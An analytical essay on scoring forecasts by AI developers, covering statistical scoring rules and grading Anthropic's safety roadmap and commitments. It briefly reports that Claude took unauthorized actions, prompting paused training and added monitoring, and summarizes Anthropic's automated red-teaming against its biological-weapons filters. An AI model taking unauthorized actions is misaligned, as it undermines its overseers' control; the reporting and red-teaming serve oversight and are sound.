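OpenAI published a follow-up on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 13% in March. For two-to-four-hour tasks, the figure rose from 23% to 46%. The success rate also varied by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

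An outside judge's verdict would depend on which wording the question used.

| What "research intern" means | Verdict from the public evidence |
|---|---|
| Carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction | Probably met |
| Also handles tasks of a few days | Unclear, because the reported figures stop at eight hours |
| Also does them without help | Probably not met, since agents finished only about a third of one-day tasks unaided in October |
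| Meaningfully speeds up OpenAI's researchers | Unclear, partly because the company's computing power grew at the same time |

The judge could confirm that the announcement came on time and matched the description from March. To check the success rates, the judge would need access to the sessions to see how often the AI reviewer was wrong and which tasks researchers chose to give the agents. If researchers handed over only tasks they expected the agents to complete, the rates would overstate the agents' ability.

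A forecaster could have avoided these problems by asking whether OpenAI would announce that it had met the goal. That question is easy to settle as yes, but it mostly tests how well forecasters predict what the company will say about itself.

### Choosing a judge in advance

The simplest protection against self-grading is a panel that the forecaster names on the day the question is published, before anyone knows which answer will suit whom. Five people would be enough. None should work for the developer, own its shares or have published a forecast on the question. Each would write a verdict before seeing the others', and the forecaster would publish all five verdicts with the reasons for them.

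A panel could borrow the review procedure used for the AI Agent Index, which records what developers disclose about AI agents. A second person independently reviewed every entry, and the two reviewers settled their differences by discussion. They differed on 37 of 1,350 entries, or about 3%. Companies had four weeks to correct mistakes, but only 23% had replied by publication, and only 4 out of 30 offered substantive comments. A panel should therefore expect most developers not to reply. It should also expect a disagreement rate much higher than 3%, because the index's reviewers were mostly checking the contents of documents, and judging whether an AI system is as good as an intern is harder.

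An agreed measurement leaves the panel less to argue about. For the research intern, it might have been:

*Outside researchers draw 200 tasks at random from the well-defined research tasks at OpenAI that they judge would take a skilled person two to five days. The answer is yes if the system produces acceptable work on at least half of them, with no more than one human correction per task.*

A sample of 200 has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the rule should also specify how to settle a result of 48%. The easiest way is to count the sample result as final.

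People should review at least some of a system's output when settling a forecast, even though this is slower than automatic marking and they will sometimes disagree. Tests that a computer can mark are quick and anyone can repeat them, but METR's *Research Update* (2025) points out that many goals, such as writing good documentation, are hard to capture this way. Developers also train models on tasks with automatic marking, so the models may be better at those than at other work. A judge who relied on automatic tests alone could overestimate how useful a system is.

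It also helps to publish in advance what evidence would reverse a verdict, because that makes it harder for the scorer to explain away such evidence later. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* does this for each of its ratings of a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. By mid-2026 it rated three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

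### Partial credit

A yes-or-no question treats a near miss and a complete failure alike. The AI 2027 scenario predicted a score of 65% for August 2025 on a test of how well AI can use a computer. *Checking in on AI-2027* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% at the end of September, and that another system scored 70% four days later. The prediction failed as a yes-or-no question, but *Checking in on AI-2027* reasonably calls it remarkably accurate.

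When the outcome is a number, a forecaster can record the size of the error and the delay instead of just a miss. The AI Futures Project combines the two by comparing the pace of events with the pace in its scenario. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had a leading company reaching $500 billion in June, and OpenAI reached that value by October. This took about six months instead of two, so the valuation rose at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

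Pace is easy to understand, but measuring it requires a known starting point. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that AI was speeding up software research less than predicted, mainly because the project had lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. The project's estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the scenario. A forecaster should save the starting data along with the forecast, much as economists keep the first published growth figures.

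Some forecasts are worded too vaguely to score. A reader of the AI Futures Project's scenario complained that it never defined "frequently". The reader had taken it to mean that a developer would retrain its model every day or week on the latest text from the internet, and thought this had not happened. Partial credit can't settle a question like this, because the reader and the forecasters are judging different predictions.

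If a panel of five splits three to two in favour of yes, the forecaster can record the outcome as 0.6. An 80% forecast is then off by 0.2 and a 50% forecast by 0.1. This is fairer than letting a single vote decide the outcome, but the forecaster has to adopt the rule before the panel votes.

### Letting AI gather the evidence

AI agents can do much of the tedious work of checking dozens of predictions every week. One tracker of AI 2027, run by someone in Hamburg with no connection to the scenario's writers, follows 53 predictions this way. Agents search for evidence each week and draft updates, and the owner approves every change of status. Each prediction has its own page with the original wording, the evidence for and against it, and what would change its rating.

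In one published summary, the tracker rated 14 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. The owner adds the first three groups to get 27 out of 53, or 51%, and considers this broadly consistent with the AI Futures Project's finding that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. But the 51% is a share of predictions, not a pace, so it means little that the two figures are close.

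The six ratings also don't include one for a failed prediction. AI 2027 expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a software test, by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. The tracker rates this kind of miss as "behind", which is fair for tracking the scenario's progress, but a forecaster scoring the prediction's accuracy would have to record the outcome as "no".

A person approving an agent's work is more likely to catch a misread source than a missed one, because they see only what the agent found. A shadow forecaster could run two agents built on different companies' models and have a person review every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements. Relying only on a developer's own model to find evidence about that developer would be unwise.

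### Two scoring rules

Once a question is settled, the Brier score measures the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Over N questions,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)².

The logarithmic score looks only at q, the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. This is p if the event happened and 1 − p if it didn't:

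logarithmic score = −(1/N) × Σ ln q.

Lower Brier and logarithmic scores are better. Someone who knows nothing about the questions can get a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69 by always saying 50%, so a forecaster who averages higher scores over many questions is doing worse than uninformed guessing.

Under either rule, forecasters get the best expected score by giving their real opinion. If an event has a true chance r of happening, someone who says p can expect a Brier score of

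r(1 − r) + (p − r)².

Nobody can avoid the first part, which comes from chance. The second part is zero only if p equals r.

The two rules differ most in how they treat a confident mistake.

| Probability given to an event that then happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 6% | 0.88 | 2.81 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |

The Brier score hardly distinguishes a 6% forecast from a 0.1% one, but the logarithmic score does. This is useful for rare but dangerous events, because a government might prepare for a 6% risk and ignore a 0.1% one. However, under the logarithmic score, a single 0% forecast for something that happens gets an infinitely bad score. A group could use the Brier score for its main results and publish the logarithmic score beside it. It should choose its main score before the outcomes are known, because the two scores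 can rank forecasters differently.

### What one outcome proves

Take the 50% that Greenblatt attributed to Anthropic for powerful AI by early 2027, and his own 6%. If it hasn't arrived by the deadline, Greenblatt gave 94% to what happened and Anthropic gave 50%. The evidence favours Greenblatt by

0.94 / 0.50 ≈ 1.9 to 1.

If it has arrived, the evidence favours Anthropic by

0.50 / 0.06 ≈ 8.3 to 1.

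A reader who initially considers the two forecasts equally likely to be right should be about 65% confident in Greenblatt's after a miss, or about 89% confident in Anthropic's after a hit. A miss is much weaker evidence because Anthropic's 50% forecast already gave it an even chance. The evidence would favour Greenblatt's forecast by more than 20 to 1 only after five independent misses of this kind.

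The result also depends on how the forecaster turned the developer's words into a number. If "we expect" meant 85% instead of 50%, a miss would favour Greenblatt by 6.3 to 1. If it meant only 25%, a miss would favour him by 1.25 to 1, which is almost no evidence. A developer can remove this doubt by giving its own probability, which also stops it from saying later that it had meant a lower one.

### Telling two forecasters apart

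Over many questions, luck matters less, but it takes surprisingly many. Suppose a developer says 80% for every event on a list and an outsider says 50%, and the events really happen 60% of the time. The formula for the expected Brier score gives

developer: 0.6 × 0.4 + (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28

outsider: 0.6 × 0.4 + (0.5 − 0.6)² = 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.25.

The outsider is better by 0.03 per question on average, but single questions vary far more than that. When an event happens, the developer's score is better by 0.21 (0.04 against 0.25). When it doesn't, the developer's score is worse by 0.39 (0.64 against 0.25). The difference therefore jumps by 0.60 depending on the outcome, and its standard deviation is

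0.60 × √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.294.

The standard error, which is the typical error in an average over N questions, is 0.294/√N. A common test is whether the gap is at least two standard errors:

2 × 0.294/√N = 0.03, so N ≈ 384.

Even with 384 independent questions, the measured gap has only about an even chance of passing the test, because luck is as likely to shrink it as to enlarge it. A four-in-five chance would require about 770 questions. At 20 questions a year, reaching 384 would take about 19 years.

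The number of questions needed to separate the forecasters falls quickly if one is much worse. If the events happened only half the time, the developer's expected score would be 0.34 and the outsider's 0.25, and about 45 questions would be enough. If they happened 65% of the time, halfway between the two forecasts, both would have the same expected score and no number of questions could separate them.

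Economists use a more general version of this calculation, the Diebold-Mariano test. It takes the difference d between two forecasters' losses on each question, averages it, and divides by the standard error of that average:

DM = (average of d) / (standard error of the average).

A large test statistic in either direction suggests that one forecaster really is better. The test works with any reasonable measure of loss and can allow for errors that are correlated over time. This matters for central banks because the same shocks affect forecasts made in neighbouring quarters. In data from 2014 to 2018, Coroneo found that the Bank of England's errors in forecasting inflation a year ahead had a correlation of 0.90 from one quarter to the next, falling to 0.32 after four quarters.

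The test's usual threshold is 1.96, but that is too easy to pass by luck in a small sample, so Coroneo required 2.57 with 20 observations. An AI forecaster with a few dozen questions would need a similarly strict threshold.

Coroneo's results also show how much the measure of loss can matter. From 2019 to 2023, the Bank of England clearly beat the simple rule that inflation will stay where it is, at every horizon tested, when Coroneo counted the plain size of each error. With other measures, which gave more weight to the largest errors or to errors in one direction, the result depended on the measure. One of them was

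loss = exp(0.5 × e) − 0.5 × e − 1,

where e is the outcome minus the forecast. An underestimate of 2 points costs 0.72, and an overestimate of 2 points costs only 0.37. A government might want something similar for AI if it would suffer more from a sudden arrival than from preparing too early. It would have to publish the formula beforehand, or it could pick whichever one favoured its preferred forecaster.

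### Testing for bias

A forecaster can be the best available and still make the same mistake every time. In *Learning from forecast errors*, a technical guide to the Bank of England's methods, Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026) separate accuracy from bias, meaning a tendency to predict too much or too little. The standard check for bias is the Mincer-Zarnowitz test, which fits a straight line through past forecasts and outcomes:

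outcome = a + b × forecast + error.

For an unbiased forecaster, a should be close to 0 and b close to 1. Suppose a developer predicts scores of 40, 60 and 80 on three tests, and its models get 50, 60 and 70. The average error is zero, so a simple check would find nothing wrong. But the line through these points is

outcome = 30 + 0.5 × forecast,

which shows that the developer's predictions were twice as spread out as the results. A reader could improve its next forecast by pulling it halfway back towards 60. A real test would need many more than three points.

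For probabilities, the equivalent check is calibration. Detecting that a developer is overconfident takes far fewer questions than showing that someone else forecasts better. In the example above, the developer says 80% every time and the events happen 60% of the time. At two standard errors, detecting that 20-point gap takes only about 24 independent questions, compared with 384 to show that the outsider is better.

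Abiry and colleagues also test efficiency, or whether forecasters make good use of the information they have. One way to test this is to look at revisions. A forecaster who takes in news promptly should be as likely to move a date earlier as later, because any predictable change should already be in the forecast. If a company's date for an automated researcher slips by a year every year, its forecasting is flawed. Outsiders can notice this long before the event, which makes revisions especially useful for AI, where many important dates are still years away.

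### Scoring a date that hasn't arrived

To make a forecast that can be scored, the forecaster needs to give probabilities for at least two dates. A single date such as "March 2028" could mean the most likely month, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening, or an ambitious target. Amodei came close to meeting this requirement in his interview with Patel, when he gave roughly even odds of a "country of geniuses" within one to three years and 90% within ten.

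Suppose a developer gives a 50% chance that an automated researcher will exist by March 2028 and an 80% chance by March 2030. An outsider gives 20% and 35%. If it doesn't exist in March 2028, the developer gave that result 50% and the outsider gave it 80%, so the evidence favours the outsider by

0.80 / 0.50 = 1.6 to 1.

If it still doesn't exist in March 2030, the total becomes

0.65 / 0.20 = 3.25 to 1.

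The second figure replaces the first, because multiplying them would count the first two years twice. If the system instead arrives between the two dates, the developer assigned that result a probability of 30% (80 minus 50) and the outsider assigned it 15% (35 minus 20), so the developer is ahead by 2 to 1.

In general, if F(t) is the probability that a forecaster gives to the event happening by time t, the forecaster gets credit for

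1 − F(t) if it hasn't happened by t,

F(t₂) − F(t₁) if it happens between t₁ and t₂.

The logarithmic score can then use this number as q. Medical researchers do the same for patients who are still alive at the end of a study, because leaving them out would make a disease look deadlier than it is. Leaving out events that haven't happened would cause a similar error. If a developer predicts ten breakthroughs by 2027 and a table scores only the three that arrive, the developer will look like an excellent forecaster.

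A yes-or-no question can settle as yes at any time but usually can't settle as no until the deadline, so a table of settled questions published in August overrepresents events that happened. Cotra's August 2026 results were useful as a progress report, but the final score can't be calculated until December.

### What a yearly league table can show

Suppose a shadow forecaster publishes a table every January covering 20 questions settled the year before. In the example with forecasts of 80% and 50%, the outsider is the better forecaster. But the developer will score better if at least 14 of the 20 events happen, which has a 25% chance, and there is a further 17% chance of an exact tie. Newspapers would probably still report whoever had the better score as the winner.

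Comparing developers with each other is even less reliable, because they forecast different things. A company that predicts next month's product release will score better than one that predicts the next scientific breakthrough, even if its forecasters are worse. The table should therefore compare each developer with an outsider on the same questions, and should not rank the companies.

It should also include a simple rule that takes no skill, such as assuming every trend will continue. Abiry and colleagues compare the Bank of England's forecasts with those of simple models because an unexpected shock affects them all, so the comparison helps separate bad luck from bad forecasting.

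Even in its first year, a yearly table can show what each side forecast, how many questions ended in dispute, how many the developer refused to put a number on, and whether anyone was badly wrong after claiming to be almost certain. Within a few years it could also reveal serious overconfidence. It can't show which of two reasonably good forecasters is better, and it should print the margin of error next to every score so that readers don't use the scores to rank them.

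Asking many small questions, such as those about benchmark scores, prices, revenue and the dates of safety reports, provides more data. These questions settle quickly and take few resources, but skill at them may not carry over to large ones. The AI Digest's respondents were good at predicting benchmark scores for 2025 and bad at predicting revenue, and neither result is much evidence of whether they could predict when the first automated researcher will arrive. A table should report scores by topic and keep the few questions about major projections separate, even if there are too few of them for any statistical test.

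Small questions also tend to have related answers. One strong new model can raise ten benchmark scores, increase its developer's revenue and trigger several safety thresholds in the same month. All three of OpenAI's danger ratings that could still be checked at the end of 2025 had risen, and they probably rose for much the same reason. If every pair of N questions has a correlation of c, they contain only as much information as

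N / (1 + (N − 1) × c)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, which is fairly weak, 100 questions are worth about 9. Adding more barely helps, because the total can never exceed 1/c, or 10 in this case. That is too few to detect even the 20-point overconfidence that 24 independent questions would reveal.

Scoring forecasts over more years tests forecasters better than adding questions does, as long as the causes of surprise differ from year to year. So does covering a wider range of subjects, because a faster model doesn't determine whether a company will publish a safety report on time. A forecaster can also group questions that depend on the same event, such as the release of one model, and count each group once when calculating the margin of error. A table of 100 questions might then contain only a dozen independent tests.

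## Tracking safety milestones and commitments

Researchers already check whether AI developers have met some of their safety goals and commitments by reading what the companies have published. Far fewer people estimate beforehand how likely the developers are to meet them.

### What a forecast adds to a compliance score

A forecast can warn that a company may miss a safety commitment while there is still time to act, whereas a compliance score comes too late to change the result. Suppose a company aims to finish a monitoring system by 1 January, and in October outside forecasters lower their estimate of its chance of doing so from 70% to 30%. The company's board, customers and regulators then have more than two months to find out what has gone wrong. If their questions lead the company to finish on time, the forecasters will score worse for having said 30%, even though their warning helped.

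A forecast also records what outsiders thought likely when the company set the goal. After a miss, the company may say everyone knew the goal was ambitious, and its critics may say they never believed in it. A dated probability shows whether either claim is true. It also helps show how much credit a success deserves, since a goal that outsiders gave a 30% chance is harder to meet than one they gave 95%.

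Commitments that depend on a condition need two probabilities. OpenAI, for example, has promised to slow down or stop if going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk. The chance of a breach in a given year is

P(breach) = P(condition arises) × P(company carries on anyway, if it arises).

If an outsider gives the condition a 10% chance of being met in a given year and thinks OpenAI would then carry on 40% of the time, the chance of a breach that year is 0.10 × 0.40 = 4%. A compliance scorer would have a 96% chance of recording no breach. A government would want to know how likely OpenAI is to break its promise once the condition is met, and a year without a breach would reveal almost nothing about that.

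Metaculus, a public forecasting site, provides a small precedent. *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because of dangerous capabilities. The question opened eleven days after Anthropic's first safety policy took effect, and 52 people made forecasts. The answer was no for all three companies. This doesn't show that any of them broke a promise, because their models may never have become dangerous enough to require a pause.

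### Anthropic's safety goals, graded twice

Anthropic has made its safety goals unusually easy to track. In February 2026 it began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals for security, alignment, policy and safeguards against misuse. It described these as "public goals" rather than hard commitments and said it would openly grade its progress (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) archives the original wording of goals the company has since completed, dropped or substantially changed.

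The table below gives Anthropic's own verdict on each closed goal, followed by a second verdict based on the original text and date. All dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

| Goal | Set | Target | Stated confidence | Changes | Anthropic's verdict | By the original text and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 19 Feb | 1 Apr | High | None | Completed by 2 Apr | Met, at most a day late |
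| Write an internal report on data retention | 19 Feb | 1 Apr | High | None | Completed 29 Mar | Met, on Anthropic's word |
| Study an extremely secure work environment, phase 1 | 2 Apr | 15 May | None given | Moved to 30 Sept | Broadly achieved | Missed |
| Build a prototype that traces AI outputs to a specific model | 2 Apr | 30 Sept | None given | Renamed afterwards | Broadly achieved in full | Probably met |
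| Publish policy proposals | 19 Feb | 1 July | None given | None | Fulfilled, as of 8 July | Met by 10 June |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 19 Feb | 1 Oct | High for some parts, moderate for others | Reworded 10 July, retired 19 Oct | None | Partly met |
| Find ways round Claude's safeguards better than outsiders do | 19 Feb | 1 Jan 2027 | Moderate | None | Completed 6 Oct | Probably met, 87 days early |

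Anthropic reports that it achieved six of the seven goals and retired the other. Judged against the original text and date, it met five, partly met one and missed one. The two gradings are closer than a sceptic might expect from a company grading itself. But seven goals is a small sample, and the only evidence for several of them is Anthropic's description of what it did.

The clearest disagreement is over the secure environment study. Anthropic wanted to know what its work would look like under extreme security, for instance on isolated networks. On 2 April it gave itself 43 days, until 15 May, to list the components it would need and make a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On 5 May it moved the deadline to 30 September, for a total of 181 days, so that it could put the resources into broader security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety.

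That may have been the right decision, and Anthropic announced it before the old deadline passed. But if the forecast question's deadline moves every time Anthropic's does, delays will never be counted. Suppose an outsider had given the study a 70% chance of meeting its deadline on 2 April. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09 if the judge accepts Anthropic's verdict, and 0.49 if the judge goes by the original date.

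The May version of Anthropic's roadmap gave the new deadline as 30 September in its log of changes but 15 September in its list of goals. Anthropic corrected the list in July and called 15 September a typo. A forecaster who had saved only the May list would have settled the question two weeks early.

The alignment goal is the hardest to grade because it had several parts. Anthropic kept the public version of Claude's Constitution up to date, and its assessments of new models now draw on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Two other parts fell short. Anthropic had planned to test its alignment arguments thoroughly, for example by checking whether its methods could catch models it had deliberately misaligned. It did some of this, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It also checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution, but stopped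 doing so routinely because it found nothing that other reviews had missed.

Dropping a check that finds nothing new is sensible, but the goal called for a systematic process, so Anthropic did not fully meet this part. The shortfall in testing matters more for judging Anthropic's forecasts, because in February the company had high confidence in the parts of its alignment assessments that didn't depend on interpretability, and much of the testing seems to fall under those parts. If so, this would be the only closed goal on which Anthropic's high confidence was at least partly misplaced.

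Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the deadline without saying whether the goal had been met. The current roadmap still lists "measures for upholding Claude's Constitution" among the things Anthropic expects to have in place by the time AI can automate research, but it no longer has a dated goal for them.

Strict grading can also be unfair to the company. Anthropic recorded its policy goal as fulfilled on 8 July, a week after the deadline, so anyone relying on the archive would mark it late. But *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) had reported the publication of the proposals on 10 June, so only Anthropic's verdict was late. The archive also gives 5 May as the completion date for the data retention goal, although Anthropic finished the report on 29 March. In May it announced that it wouldn't set a follow-up goal, within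 the six weeks it had allowed itself to decide.

The content of the policy goal is more debatable than its date. Anthropic's June framework would require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks and publish the results, and would let a government agency intervene based on them. The proposal is substantial, but the original goal was a set of "ambitious" proposals for managing risks "globally", and reasonable judges could disagree about whether the framework is ambitious or global enough.

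Anthropic's best result was in red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The company pays outsiders bounties for finding jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards, and it wanted an internal method at least as good as all of those outsiders combined. It built an automated system and tested it on eight questions against three generations of its biological weapons filters, which gave 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

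Anthropic had only moderate confidence in this goal in February, so meeting it almost three months early suggests that its forecast was too cautious. However, the test did not fully match the goal's original wording, which covered chemical as well as biological weapons. Anthropic reported results only for biological ones. The test also used the best submission on each question as the benchmark, rather than everyone's findings combined, and a crowd might find a wider variety of jailbreaks. An outside judge would want to see the full comparison, which Anthropic plans to describe in a later post.

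Anthropic deserves credit for making these criticisms possible. It kept the old wording beside the new, logged even a mistaken date, and volunteered that its alignment testing had fallen short of its plans. Its public roadmap leaves out some details to protect security and trade secrets, but all full-time employees can read the complete version.

### Forecasts for the goals still open

Five goals were open when Anthropic last updated the roadmap on 19 October. A shadow forecaster could save each goal's wording and deadline from that day, then publish the probability that Anthropic will say it met the goal and the probability that an independent panel will agree. Anthropic has taken up to 19 days after a deadline to publish its verdict, so waiting six weeks after each deadline should be enough. The panel could use Anthropic's account as evidence but would have to compare it with the saved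 wording.

These are sample forecasts as of 5 December 2026.

| Goal | Target | Anthropic says it met the goal | Panel agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy proposal on evaluators who work inside AI companies | 15 Dec 2026 | 92% | 80% |
| Fully automated investigation of attacks | 1 Jan 2027 | 65% | 40% |
| "Eyes on everything" monitoring of AI development | 1 Jan 2027 | 50% | 25% |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 Jan 2027 | 93% | 88% |
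| Security improvements in many areas | 1 July 2027 | 60% | 40% |

The policy goals look easiest, partly because Anthropic published its last set of proposals three weeks early and has been working on embedded evaluators for months. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out what these evaluators need, including expertise and independence from the company, and in November Amodei made them one of five principles for legislation. The proposal has to cover how to fund evaluators, what access they need and how to protect their independence. In September, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for access and no settled system of funding. The panel might find a hurried proposal incomplete, which is the main reason for the lower forecast of 80%.

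Anthropic can meet its goal on the pace of development either by publishing a proposal or by explaining why it decided not to, so failing is almost impossible. A forecaster who cares about the policy should separately forecast whether Anthropic will publish a proposal.

Proportionally, the two columns differ most for the monitoring goal. Its title refers only to moving "toward" complete monitoring, so Anthropic could reasonably call partial progress a success. The text, however, calls for comprehensive records of all of Anthropic's critical AI development and for AI to analyse them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training environments to add real-time monitoring and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic is clearly working on the problem, but its monitoring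 still had serious gaps only a few months before the deadline.

Automated investigations should be easier, because Anthropic will start with cyberattacks on only some of its products. But a panel would have difficulty judging whether the investigations are "effective", because it would need to know how many attacks the system missed, and Anthropic may not want to tell attackers that.

The security goal requires Anthropic to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements. In October, Anthropic added two areas to the list, the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platform. A forecaster should save both versions, because Anthropic could complete a strong majority of the old list but not of the new one.

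The probabilities in each column add up to the expected number of goals met, which is about 3.6 of the five by Anthropic's own account and about 2.7 by the panel's. The difference of almost one goal is a forecast of how generously Anthropic will grade itself, and anyone can check it by the end of August 2027. All ten probabilities are judgements based on seven past goals and a few months of news, and another forecaster could easily differ by 15 percentage points on any of them.

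### Scorecards for the whole industry

Outsiders have also scored many companies at once. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Apple signed a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed how well all 16 had kept these commitments.

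They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 52%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

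The two researchers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. They disagreed on about seven indicators per company, and the whole team settled these by discussion. OpenAI leads Anthropic, which scored 80%, by one indicator, so the order of the top two means very little. The gap between OpenAI and Apple is 21 indicators, which no plausible rescoring would reverse.

Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found too little public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so a zero doesn't show that the company broke it. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about how it protects its model weights. The method can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them don't make models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting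 children because it works with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and relies more on expert judgement. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, including survey responses from five of them. The index's 37 indicators cover six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

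Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta scored 1.32, and the other five companies all scored below 0.9. Even the leaders got no more than a D+ for their plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The index grades companies on their safety conduct, not mainly on whether they keep their promises, so a company that promises nothing will still get a poor grade for having no safety plan. The index is useful to forecasters because it comes out twice a year and 35 of its 37 indicators also appeared in the previous edition. Few other measures of safety conduct are repeated this regularly. Before the next edition, an outsider could publish a probability that Anthropic's score will rise above 2.66, although a change of reviewers could also move the score.

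### What public evidence misses

A low score on either scorecard can reflect bad practice or secrecy. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It didn't try to assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. A company that protects its models well but doesn't disclose how can therefore score worse than one that publishes an impressive policy and ignores it.

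Small breaches are especially hard to see from outside. In the version history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the policy's first year. For example, one round of safety tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. Outsiders know about them because the company looked for and reported them, so a scorer who simply counted known lapses would penalize Anthropic for disclosing them.

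Public evidence also rarely shows whether a commitment changed anything. Every company that Wang and colleagues scored had reported what its models could do, but companies would do that anyway to attract customers. We can't credit the White House commitments with this reporting without knowing what the companies would have done otherwise. A forecast made before the companies signed would have helped. If outsiders had given a practice a 95% chance without any agreement, its later adoption would be little evidence that the agreement had an effect.

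### When a company rewrites the promise

Anthropic made its most important change to a commitment on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic had described the policy, which explains how it handles catastrophic risks, as making that commitment since it was first published in September 2023. The promise implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet this condition.

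Anthropic said parts of its old approach had not worked. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the strongest protections might be impossible for one company to provide alone. Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers could take the lead. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and adds the roadmap and regular risk reports.

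In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, replied that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Under the new policy, Anthropic aims to make a strong argument that its models are safe, but it also judges whether the argument is strong enough. He worried that the company would no longer stay ready to pause, and that other developers would weaken their commitments.

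In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund were fairly critical at first but became more positive. They had always thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. An escape clause had also let it lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. They preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep, and valued the extra information in the roadmap and risk reports. But they noted that Anthropic would still mostly be "grading its own homework".

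Williams and Freund make a good case that the old promise was weaker than it looked. That doesn't fully answer the complaint from people who took it at face value, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic had not corrected that impression. A shadow forecast could have partly corrected it. If outsiders had published a 10% chance in 2024 that Anthropic would pause when its policy required it, anyone deciding whether to work for the company or support it would have had a better idea of how much to rely on the promise.

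The Future of Life Institute reported that by July, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. Some cited what competitors were doing. It isn't clear how far Anthropic's decision influenced them, since some of these changes may have come before it.

A tracker should record a promise like this as withdrawn, with the date, rather than as kept or broken. It should also keep checking whether the old wording would have required the company to act. Otherwise a developer could keep a perfect record by dropping each commitment just before it became hard to keep.

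Anthropic's thresholds show how hard that can be. Its old policy required it to explain in detail how it had reduced the risks of misalignment if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model had not crossed this threshold, but that this was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, a new policy replaced the threshold with a higher one, which requires AI to compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, but a forecasting question about whether it would declare the old threshold crossed by December would no longer have had an official answer.

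In April Anthropic clarified that the new threshold refers to doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. It described this as a minor change to the wording, but by the formula Tadepalli uses for software progress, doubling research labour alone multiplies the rate of progress by only 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46. Anyone who had read the February text as referring to productivity would have expected the threshold to be crossed much sooner.

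Anthropic revises the policy often enough for forecasters to make predictions about the changes. It had published nine versions by 8 July 2026, five of them since 24 February. Most of the changes were small, and some made the policy stricter. In late April, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. Further changes are nearly certain, so a forecaster should choose one commitment and ask whether the company will weaken it before a given date.

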